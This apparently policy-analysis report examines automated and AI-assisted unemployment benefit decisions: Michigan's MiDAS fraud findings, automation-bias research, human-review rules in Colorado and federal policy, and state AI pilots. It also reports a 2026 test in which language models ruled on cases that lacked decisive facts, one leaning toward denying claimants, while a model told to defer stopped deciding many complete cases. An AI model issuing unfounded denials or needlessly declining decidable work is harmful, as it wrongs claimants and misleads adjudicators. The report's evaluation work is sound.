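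| Michelle Davison | Employees took every recorded step but one. | Moved the case from fact-finding to adjudication |

Agency staff had worked on all five files, but that is weak evidence of who decided them. The agency's witness on Mendyk's file testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against her. The witness did not address the batch entries. An agency can sincerely report that a person was involved in a case even if that person only opened it.

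Davison's file is more worrying because people handled it and still got it wrong. They had a returned letter and a new address, but they were applying the same logic trees as the software, and she had not answered the questionnaire. She won her appeal in 2017. Judge David Lawson thought it made no difference to the plaintiffs' injury whether a person or the software had applied the rule. An examiner who must apply the same rule to the same inputs will reach the same result.

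The same problem probably explains most of the errors over wages. Averaged wages were behind 72% of the first reversals among findings with some staff involvement, so thousands of wrong findings went out even though staff had played some part in them. Thirteen identical weekly wages should have made an examiner curious, but averaging was agency policy, so many examiners may not have thought it was their job to question it.

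### The price of disagreeing

Under CSG's proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject MiDAS's recommendation but not to accept it. An examiner who reviewed 30 recommendations a day and doubted ten of them would have had to send those ten cases to her manager, while CSG was also urging the agency to find fraud more readily. She would probably have started accepting the recommendations that were less obviously wrong.

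The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a manager should know if an examiner is clearing real fraud. But a manager could learn the same thing by checking a sample of each examiner's decisions, including the ones that agreed with the software. Instead of adopting CSG's plan, the UIA let the software decide many cases without an examiner, so there is no evidence from Michigan on how the approval step would have worked.

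### Experiments on people who review a machine's advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the instruments contradicted a recommendation, the students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the instruments were completely reliable.

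Experts do better than students, but by less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
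| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training people to use AI does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on it. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with the help of a chatbot's recommendations, and for half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes than the 2024 model used in the study, but reviewers may not get any better at catching them, because people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to check it.

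Another experiment from 2025 is more directly relevant to CSG's plan. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people a labeling task with AI suggestions. Some of them had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, while paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference.

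The main contrary evidence from government comes from the Netherlands. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with 2,854 participants, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. This is good evidence that officials don't trust advice more just because it comes from a computer. But an official who trusts both sources equally can still accept a wrong answer from either, and the experiments did not test whether participants could tell when the advice was mistaken. The civil servants also took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary.

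### Caseworkers who overrode a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores, and nobody told the workers.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This held even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, so a rule like the one CSG proposed does not always make people accept a wrong recommendation.

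The workers missed some wrong scores, and the study could not show that each override was right. Still, it is more relevant to a benefits agency than a test with students because it took place on the job, with real consequences.

A later study of the same hotline, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), covered four years of decisions. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%, but their effect on accuracy was more mixed.

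From 2014, software in Poland's job centers sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff were free to change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group in Warsaw. Lack of time and fear of supervisors seem more likely explanations than the software being nearly always right, because it relied on a short questionnaire about people's lives.

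The Allegheny workers probably did better because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so a strange score stood out. A Michigan examiner with an unanswered questionnaire had the employer's quarterly total but nothing from the claimant to compare it with. A phone call to the cook from the earlier example would have revealed that she started work in week nine and that the flag was wrong.

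### How much review removes

In the earlier example, an imaginary agency flagged 670 claims, of which 180 were fraudulent and 490 honest. Suppose its staff review all of them.

| | Correct fraud findings | Wrong fraud findings | Share of findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| Reviewers who judge four cases in five correctly | 144 | 98 | 40% |
| Reviewers who accept four flags in five, right or wrong | 144 | 392 | 73% |

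Even the careful reviewers leave an agency with two wrong findings for every three correct ones, because so many of the flags were wrong. The only effect of the other reviewers is to let 36 frauds go. These reviewers still reject a fifth of all flags, so an agency that looked only at how often its staff overrode the software might conclude that they were checking it.

The November 2026 simulation *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that an AI system flags 80% of the errors visible in a food-aid file, and that a reviewer who spends five minutes on a flag corrects a real error 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, the state fixes 64% of the visible errors. An ordinary search of one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time.

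On these assumptions, AI flags combined with statistical risk scores brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below a 6% payment error rate, the level at which states must start paying part of the benefits. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it, but the review typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone brought only 19 below it, because they cannot catch income that an applicant never mentioned.

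The study's simulated reviewers make only one kind of mistake, which is that they can fail to confirm a true error. A false flag takes five minutes of their time and does no other harm. They never reduce a correct benefit, which is the mistake that automation bias would produce. By its own account, the study does not measure wrongful denials or delays.

Suppose reviewers uphold four in five correct flags and one in five false ones. If 80% of flags are right, as the simulation assumes, 100 flags would lead to 64 corrections and four new errors. If only 27% are right, as in the fraud example, they would lead to about 22 corrections and 15 new errors. So the results may hold for payment mistakes but not for fraud.

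### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system because an agency or vendor can point to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a frontline worker who had little control over the software.

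Michigan's contractors made this kind of argument, saying that examiners had decided the plaintiffs' cases. They lost that motion, but they might have had a better chance if the agency had kept worse records of what the software did.

California's new privacy regulations show how a reviewer can also take a system outside the law. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she:

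- knows how to interpret and use the output
- analyzes it along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision

The test is demanding as written. But a company that passes it is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, and it can pass without showing how many wrong outputs its reviewer catches. The regulations cover businesses, not public benefits, so they do not affect California's unemployment agency.

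The reply to Green is that oversight fails when agencies do it badly. Reviewers can catch errors, as the Allegheny workers did, if they have time, their own evidence and the authority to disagree. Removing reviewers would be worse, since Michigan's computer-only findings had the highest reversal rate.

Both sides could accept most of this. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. He does not want agencies to remove the reviewers and keep the software. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) makes a related proposal that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards, and no longer defer to an agency simply because it is expert.

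The main disagreement is over who should have to prove that human review works. If it works only under good conditions, someone has to check that those conditions exist, and a claimant can't do that from outside the agency. The agency can do it fairly cheaply by mixing old cases with known answers into its reviewers' work and counting how many wrong flags they catch. It seems reasonable to ask for that number before relying on the reviewers as a safeguard.

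### What current rules require

Unemployment agencies already have stricter rules on human review than most users of AI do. Merit employees must decide eligibility, and both the Labor Department's 2015 letter and Michigan's 2017 law require a person to make any fraud finding. Congress temporarily loosened the hiring rules during the pandemic so that states could add staff quickly.

Merit staffing alone would not have helped Davison, whose file was full of employees' names. The Department's requirement that states contact claimants and let them respond is more useful, because it gives reviewers information the software did not have.

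The main federal policy on government AI is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators, and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. According to Caputo, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it does not govern a state's unemployment software, even though federal money pays for much of the administration.

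Colorado has gone further in defining what a reviewer must do. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including eligibility for public benefits. After an adverse decision, a person can ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines. Michigan's process would not have met much of that definition.

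| What Colorado requires of the reviewer | What happened under MiDAS |
|---|---|
| Authority to approve, change or override the decision | Staff could make findings, but from the same logic trees. |
| Considers the relevant primary evidence available | The system could not read Nathan Gazza's faxed reply. |
| Training to conduct the review | FAST trained staff to use the software, which is not the same thing. |
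| Does not default to the system's output | A missing answer led to a fraud finding, whoever handled the case. |
| Enough information to understand the output's limits and main factors | Unclear |

The law might not cover a system like MiDAS, though. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), interprets the law as excluding many systems that don't use machine learning. The text seems broader than that. It covers any technology that computes a classification from personal data to help decide something about a person, and a logic tree fits that description fairly well.

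The fraud exception is a bigger obstacle because the law does not treat "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification, as consequential decisions. A fraud flag or an identity hold could therefore fall outside the law, while the denial that follows might be covered. The law applies to a "person doing business in Colorado" and does not specify whether that includes a state agency.

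Even where the right to a human reviewer applies, the reviewer steps in only after the decision, if the person asks and to the extent that review is "commercially reasonable". That right would have done little for the many Michigan claimants who did not hear of their fraud findings in time.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published in August 2026, would improve notice somewhat. An organization would have to send written notice by two methods if it has two ways to reach the person, and explain the specific reasons for the decision and the roles that the system and any human reviewer played. If it decided against someone because information was missing, it would have to tell her so and list what it needed, but it would not have to accept the new information until she asked for a human review.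 Notice would also count as given once the organization had sent it to the last known address, so Davison's returned letter would apparently have been enough.

The state issued a revised draft on October 6, and final rules are due by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. It is unclear how firmly the state will enforce them at first. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organizations adjust. The Chamber objected that such a promise would not bind the office later and asked for a delay of at least twelve months. Individuals cannot sue under the law. In a case brought by the AI company xAI, a federal court has barred the attorney general from acting on violations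 that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement.

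## Can current AI systems tell when the facts are insufficient?

Current AI systems mostly can't tell when the facts are insufficient unless someone designs them to check. In a 2026 test on Colorado unemployment cases, four widely used AI systems recognized only 15% of the cases that lacked a fact needed for a decision, and ruled on the rest anyway. A method that made a model list the legal requirements and check each one raised the figure to 89%, though only on cases written for the test. Several states have started to use or test similar models in their unemployment programs.

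### What the agencies use

| State | What the tool does | Who decides | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (pilot) | Suggests topics and drafts follow-up questions to the claimant or employer | Adjudicator | No gain in drafting time or average quality in a randomized trial |
| New Hampshire | Interviews the claimant and employer, then summarizes their answers | Adjudicator | None |
| Utah | Interviews the claimant, then writes a summary and timeline | Adjudicator | None |
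| Nevada | Drafts a ruling on an appeal | Appeals referee, who must sign off | Up to 75% faster decisions, according to the agency |
| Ohio | Rewrote the adjudication manual in plain language | Adjudicator | About 30% less research time, according to the agency |

In 2025, New Hampshire was testing a tool that lets claimants describe in their own words how they lost their jobs. Google's Gemini model then asks follow-up questions based on the state's rules, and it questions employers in the same way. The adjudicator gets a summary but can also read the original answers, state official Richard Lavers explained in Route Fifty's *New Hampshire’s benefits program embraces AI amid modernization push* (2025). He expected the tool to go live within three or four months. It was still in testing that June, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America’s Unemployment Safety Net?*, a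 report on a panel discussion.

Utah's tool works similarly. Novatio (2026), the company that built it, announced that the tool had gone from concept to production in nine weeks. A Utah manager quoted in the press release said it had "the potential" to reduce follow-up calls, but the release includes no measurements.

Nevada's tool comes closest to making the decision itself. After an appeal hearing, it reviews the record, looks up the law and drafts a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the agency planned to start using it within weeks. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The agency's director said his staff had fixed these problems. The contract requires nine out of ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers.

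In its award application, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR had claimed the 75% reduction about six months earlier, when the tool was still in testing. That figure is hard to interpret. Officials said the tool needs five minutes for a ruling that takes a person from 10 minutes to several hours, but the referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. The simplest appeals could therefore take longer than before.

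Ohio took less risk. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) reports that the state used AI to shorten and clarify a 470-page manual and expects claims to move about 5% faster as a result. This work doesn't involve the facts of any claim, so the AI can't misjudge them, but an error in the manual could affect many cases.

Federal guidance is unclear on what such tools may do. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites a January 2021 letter in which the Department of Labor said that only merit employees may do the analysis of facts that leads to a determination. A strict reading could rule out tools that analyze a case for an adjudicator. But a 2012 federal handbook accepts that some states let software decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant searched for work, provided that the facts "lead to only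 one conclusion". If they don't, an adjudicator must step in. A state that relies on the handbook therefore needs software that can detect when the facts support more than one conclusion.

### Colorado's trial

Colorado tested its tool much more carefully. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs, each alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The state's quality assurance staff then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the adjudicators had used the tool to produce.

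The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reviewers had no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without it. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, although only half thought it saved time. For complex cases, they spent as much time editing the drafts as they saved on writing.

The trial also shows why a comparison with past performance can mislead. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited questions to the ones the agency had sent, by 54% to 31%, but they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial, by 56% to 26%. Without that control group, the tool would have looked like a success. The adjudicators who took part may have been better than average, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that others would check their work. Neither Ohio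 nor Nevada mentions a control group for its figures.

The trial found no saving in drafting time and did not measure how long whole decisions took. Arnold Ventures, a funder of the project, nevertheless refers in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions."

The two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed wrote clearly better questionnaires with it, so it might help weaker staff most, though this is based on only two people. Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged just 22% of the time, and their edits improved it, so automation bias does not seem to have been a serious problem here.

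The adjudicators, not the tool, decided whether a claim needed more facts. They asked for more in 87% of claims, whether or not they had the tool that week. The trial therefore does not show whether a model could make that judgment.

### A test with the facts removed

Afane and colleagues tested whether AI systems can tell when the facts are insufficient. With access to the Colorado labor department's training materials, they wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law, most of which describe a claim and ask for a decision. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the correct answer was "inconclusive".

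The researchers gave the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. Each system also received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages and supplies them to the model with the question. Lack of access to the law therefore could not explain a wrong answer.

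| System | Complete cases decided correctly | Incomplete cases recognized as incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |

GPT 5.2 scored highest of the four systems, at 54% overall, but a program that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 56%.

The systems were worse at detecting a single gap than several. When four facts were missing, GPT 5.2 deferred 70% of the time. When one was missing, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each deferred 7% of the time. A file with one gap looks much like a complete file, so a busy adjudicator would most need a warning in these cases.

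Sonnet 4.5 also tended to rule against the claimant, finding her ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none contained a disqualifying fact. The effect resembles that of MiDAS's default findings, but MiDAS was following a written rule, and it is not clear why Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward denial.

The wording of the standard prompt probably explains part of the failure. The prompt told each system that it was an expert and asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph, without mentioning that it could decline to decide. The 15% average is a fair estimate of what an agency would get if its staff typed in a case and asked for the answer, but a poor guide to what the same models can do with better instructions.

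### Why telling a model to defer was not enough

The researchers next gave three of the systems much more explicit instructions. The systems had to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, name the missing facts, and assume nothing the case did not state. They also had to check every deadline, threshold and legal requirement. To keep the test manageable, the researchers let them assume the claimant was available for work and had earned enough to qualify.

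| Model | Incomplete cases recognized, before and after | Complete cases decided correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 44% | 84% → 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 15% → 65% | 90% → 88% |
| GPT 5.2 | 30% → 90% | 85% → 68% |

GPT 5.2 became very good at spotting incomplete cases, but it also stopped deciding many complete ones. An instruction to defer can make a model more cautious without making it better at telling which missing facts matter.

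A model instructed to check every requirement and assume nothing could easily treat an irrelevant omission as a gap. Suppose the warehouse worker in the earlier example lost her job because the warehouse closed, and her file does not mention whether she had ever received a warning for lateness. A warning would matter if her employer had fired her for misconduct, but it has no bearing on a layoff. Asking about it would delay her claim needlessly, because a round of fact-finding can take weeks.

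Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case, so the tradeoff is not inevitable. But it still ruled on more than half of the incomplete cases.

More elaborate reasoning did not help either. The researchers kept the instructions to defer and tried five established techniques with GPT 5.2, such as having it reason step by step or having several copies of the model debate the answer. It recognized only 49% to 64% of the incomplete cases, down from 90% with the instructions alone. The study does not explain the drop, but longer reasoning may give a model more chances to fill a gap with a plausible assumption. When the researchers added an explicit search for gaps to these techniques, recognition rose to between 84% and 96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74%.

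### Listing the requirements first

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), breaks the task into separate steps. It first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance, without drawing any conclusions from them. Three calls to a language model follow:

1. The first call turns the passages into a checklist of what the law requires and what an adjudicator should consider.
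2. The second compares each item with the case. It marks the item as satisfied, quoting the relevant words, or as unaddressed. For unaddressed items, it judges whether the missing fact could change the outcome.
3. The third acts as a supervisor. It rechecks both earlier steps and can overturn them.

If no critical gap in the facts remains, the system makes a decision. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" and lists the facts still needed. It accepts any stated fact that nobody contradicts, but treats a conflict between claimant and employer on a decisive point as a gap. Unlike MiDAS, it never counts silence for or against either side.

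In the study's notation, the gaps in a case are G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by F}, where R is the set of requirements and F is the set of facts. The system may decide only when G is empty. In the rest of the study, a gap is clearly a requirement that the facts leave open. Taken literally, though, the formula also counts a requirement that the claimant clearly fails, and such a failure should lead to a denial.

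The case from the first section, of the worker who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, shows how this works. Under Colorado's guidance, the cut must have been unreasonable and the worker must have objected to it. A checklist for the case might look like this:

| What the adjudicator needs to know | What the file shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the cut, compared with local pay? | 29%, to $7 below the bottom of the local range | Answered |
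| What were the employer's finances like? | The employer cited budget constraints. | Answered, unless someone disputes it |
| Did the cut apply to everyone in the same job? | Nothing | Gap |
| Did similar workers accept it? | Nothing | Gap |
| Did the worker object and refuse the new terms? | The worker quit within a week. | Gap, because quitting doesn't show that the worker objected first |

A system that goes straight to a decision would probably find good cause based on the low wage. The checklist instead leads to "inconclusive" and to questions an adjudicator could send the same day. If the answers show that everyone took the same cut and the worker never complained, the claim could well fail.

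The study's other example involves a worker who lost a job for using a non-prescribed controlled substance at work, under a rule with five requirements. The models reached the right result when all five facts were present. When one was removed, the standard models still ruled on the case, while SPEC answered "inconclusive". This kind of case is easier to handle with a checklist because each fact is either present or missing. Whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" depends on several considerations at once, and a model could consider them all and still weigh them badly.

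### What each step contributed

SPEC used Sonnet 4.5 as its underlying model and got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right. The researchers then removed or merged parts of it to see which mattered.

| Version | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89% | 89% |
| Same fixed prompts for every case, not prompts written for each one | 86% | 83% |
| Checklist and fact check merged | 85% | 73% |
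| Fact check and supervisor merged | 85% | 70% |
| All three steps merged | 83% | 75% |

The table supports the claim that keeping all three steps separate helps, by around 15 points. The researchers concluded that the supervisor contributed most, because merging it with the fact check caused the largest drop, but the evidence for that is weak. The three merged versions differ by at most five points on incomplete cases, or about seven cases out of 139, which could be chance. Merging all three steps did slightly better on these cases than merging two.

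The checklist may matter as much as the number of steps. With everything merged into a single step, Sonnet 4.5 still recognized 75% of incomplete cases, compared with 44% when it was only told to defer.

The balance also depended on the underlying model. SPEC decided more cases than it should have with Gemini 3 and deferred more readily with GPT 5.2. An agency that switched models would need to test the whole system again.

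### How far the results carry over to real files

The researchers made their incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones. Real files can be unclear in other ways. An employer may give a vague account, two witnesses may disagree, or it may be uncertain whether a fact matters. The study covered one state and did not use real claims or have adjudicators work with the tool. The main text does not describe a separate set of questions held back for a final check, so SPEC may do somewhat worse on new cases.

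The developers have also replaced these models with newer ones, which may do better. That needs testing, because the older models did not fail for lack of legal ability. They decided 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly.

The models an agency can use may also be weaker than the ones in the study. Colorado required claimants' data to stay on its own systems, so the researchers in the adjudicator trial built their tool on a small open model, Llama 3 8B.

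Afane and colleagues argue that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice, because adjudicators in the Colorado trial sought more facts in 87% of claims. This holds against the standard prompt. But if 87% of cases were incomplete, GPT 5.2 with instructions to defer would score about 87% overall (0.87 × 90% + 0.13 × 68%), only two points behind SPEC. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would also score 87%. The 87% may not represent an ordinary caseload, since the trial sample included only people who had quit, and many layoffs need little fact-finding.

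A high share of incomplete files also makes the decisions themselves less reliable. For 100 claims, 87 of them incomplete, the study's accuracy figures imply roughly the following:

| System | Decisions made too early | Correct decisions on complete files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 80 | 11 |
| GPT 5.2 with instructions to defer | 9 | 9 |
| SPEC | 10 | 12 |

SPEC is right 89% of the time both when the facts are sufficient and when they aren't, yet nearly half of its decisions would be made without enough facts. Fraud flags have the same base-rate problem. Some of these early decisions would turn out to be right, but the adjudicator couldn't tell which. SPEC's "inconclusive" answers would be far more reliable, with about 77 correct and at most one or two mistaken. On a caseload like this, its lists of missing facts would be more useful to an adjudicator than its decisions.

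### Evidence from other fields

Researchers call a model's choice not to answer "abstention." Afane and colleagues review earlier work in which models struggled with it in other fields too. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that larger models were no better at abstaining and that training models to reason made them worse at it. A 2026 study of medical questions reached similar conclusions.

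The interview tools in New Hampshire and Utah also depend on asking the right question. QuestBench, a 2025 test, used logic and math problems with one piece of information missing. Models that could solve the complete versions picked the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time. In MediQ, a 2024 simulation of medical consultations, prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses 11% less accurate than having them answer immediately. The state tools have the advantage of written rules that set out which facts matter, and they may be well trained, but it is hard to tell without published results.

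Better calibration, meaning closer agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that the worker with the pay cut had good cause, and it is right in 80% of such cases. Even with that perfect calibration, asking the worker one question could settle much of the remaining doubt, and the percentage doesn't show which question to ask.

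### Finding the right law

A checklist is useful only if it comes from the right law. The Colorado test supplied the law to every system, but an adjudicator or referee may have to find it with a search tool.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about states' unemployment statutes, such as whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. They took the correct answers from a comparison of state laws that Department of Labor attorneys compile each year. Precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes" that the tool got right.

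| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had built | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Of the two commercial products, Westlaw AI found most of the laws but also reported many that did not exist. For Alaska, it said the state could deduct food-stamp debts and cited unrelated sections. It may have been at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. Lexis+ AI missed more than two-thirds of the laws it should have found.

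The official answers were also incomplete. The attorneys had listed ten states with programs that let people collect benefits while starting a business, or with laws allowing such programs. STARA found nine of them and five more that the attorneys had missed. After the researchers corrected errors like this, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. But they concentrated on checking STARA's apparent mistakes, and similar checks might have raised the commercial tools' scores too. The 83% is therefore the fairer figure for comparing the three.

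These tools answer a different question from the one an adjudicator faces on a single claim, and a search within one state's law should be easier. But the errors matter for a system like Nevada's. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a state official says that the AI finds the applicable law and referees then "simply verify" that it is the right one. A referee who reads the cited section has a good chance of noticing that it doesn't apply. If the tool omits an exception that would have helped the claimant, the referee has no citation to check and would have to do the research the tool was supposed to replace.

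## When should an AI aid hand the case to a person?

An AI aid should refer a case to a person when acting on its own estimate would, on average, cost more than a review. Under plausible assumptions about these costs, software can pay claims that are very likely to be proper but should almost never deny a claim. The cutoffs depend on how good the reviewers are and on whether the software's probabilities are accurate, which an agency can only find out by checking some claims at random.

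### Paying, denying or referring

Let p be the probability that a claim is improper, meaning the claimant is not entitled to the payment. Suppose a wrong payment costs $1,000, a wrong denial costs $5,000, and a review costs $100. For now, assume the reviewer is always right. The expected cost is then p × $1,000 for paying, (1 − p) × $5,000 for denying, and $100 for referring the claim to a reviewer.

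| Probability that the claim is improper | Pay | Deny | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $4,750 | $100 | Pay |
| 27% | $270 | $3,650 | $100 | Refer |
| 83% | $830 | $850 | $100 | Refer |
| 99% | $990 | $50 | $100 | Deny |

Paying is cheapest when p is below 0.10 ($100 ÷ $1,000). Denying is cheapest only when p is above 0.98, because the chance that the claim is proper has to be below 0.02 ($100 ÷ $5,000). Between 0.10 and 0.98, the agency should refer the case to a person.

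These amounts are illustrative. At the average benefit, $1,000 is about two weeks of payments and $5,000 is about 11. The $100 would pay for two and a half hours of a reviewer's time at the $40 an hour that *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes.

The weight an agency gives a wrong denial relative to a wrong payment matters most, and people will disagree about the right ratio. The claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong denial, so an agency that counted only its own money would give that error almost no weight and deny anyone whose claim raised a doubt. Every cutoff implies some ratio, even if nobody has written it down, so it seems better for an agency to choose one openly and publish it.

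*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, traces the rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. In the rule's general form, the system declines when the expected loss from answering is at least as high as the loss from declining, according to *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025). If both kinds of error carry the same loss and a referral carries a fifth of it, the system refers every claim whose probability of fraud, p, is from 0.2 to 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that it then makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. An agency needs to know reliably which side of a cutoff a claim is on, which is easier than knowing its exact probability.

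### Reviewers who make mistakes

Referring a case to a person helps less if that person may get it wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a system bases the decision to refer a case on the reviewer's likely errors as well as its own. In the paper's example, a model is unreliable at detecting unpigmented melanomas, but if the doctor is even worse, it may be better for the model to classify those cases.

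In the unemployment example, the cost of a referral becomes:

$100 + p × m × $1,000 + (1 − p) × w × $5,000

Here m is the share of improper claims the reviewer pays by mistake, and w is the share of proper claims she denies by mistake.

| Reviewer | Referral is cheapest when p is |
|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| Wrong on 5% of proper and 5% of improper claims | 0.29 to 0.97 |
| Wrong on 20% of each | 0.61 to 0.93 |
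| Accepts 80% of flags, right or wrong | Never |

The lower cutoff moves much more than the upper one because weak reviewers deny some proper claims, and those errors are expensive. A reviewer who accepts flags regardless of the facts never helps, because her decisions are a random mix of payments and denials, and her review adds $100 to the cost of each.

For the imaginary agency with 670 flags (180 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones), paying every flagged claim would cost $180,000. With human review, the total cost would be $67,000 if reviewers were always right, $198,500 if they were right 95% of the time, and $593,000 if they were right 80% of the time. On these assumptions, the agency would do slightly better by paying every flagged claim than by using reviewers who are right 95% of the time.

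The calculation shows that a review that wrongly denies even one honest claimant in 20 can do more harm than the fraud it stops. I still would not conclude that agencies should ignore flags, because the calculation treats every flagged claim as equally suspicious, and $1,000 is far too low a cost for organized identity theft.

### Too few reviewers

When staff cannot review every case in the referral band, reviewing one case delays or displaces another, so the effective cost of a review is higher than $100. At an effective cost of $400, with perfect reviewers, the band narrows to between 0.40 and 0.92.

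Staff should start with the cases where a review saves the most. If software may both pay and deny claims, those are the cases with p near 0.83, where either action would cost about $833. If software may only pay, a review saves more as p rises, so staff should start with the most suspicious claims and the agency should pay the least suspicious ones without review. If the agency left them all in a queue, the staff shortage would lead to holds that claimants cannot appeal.

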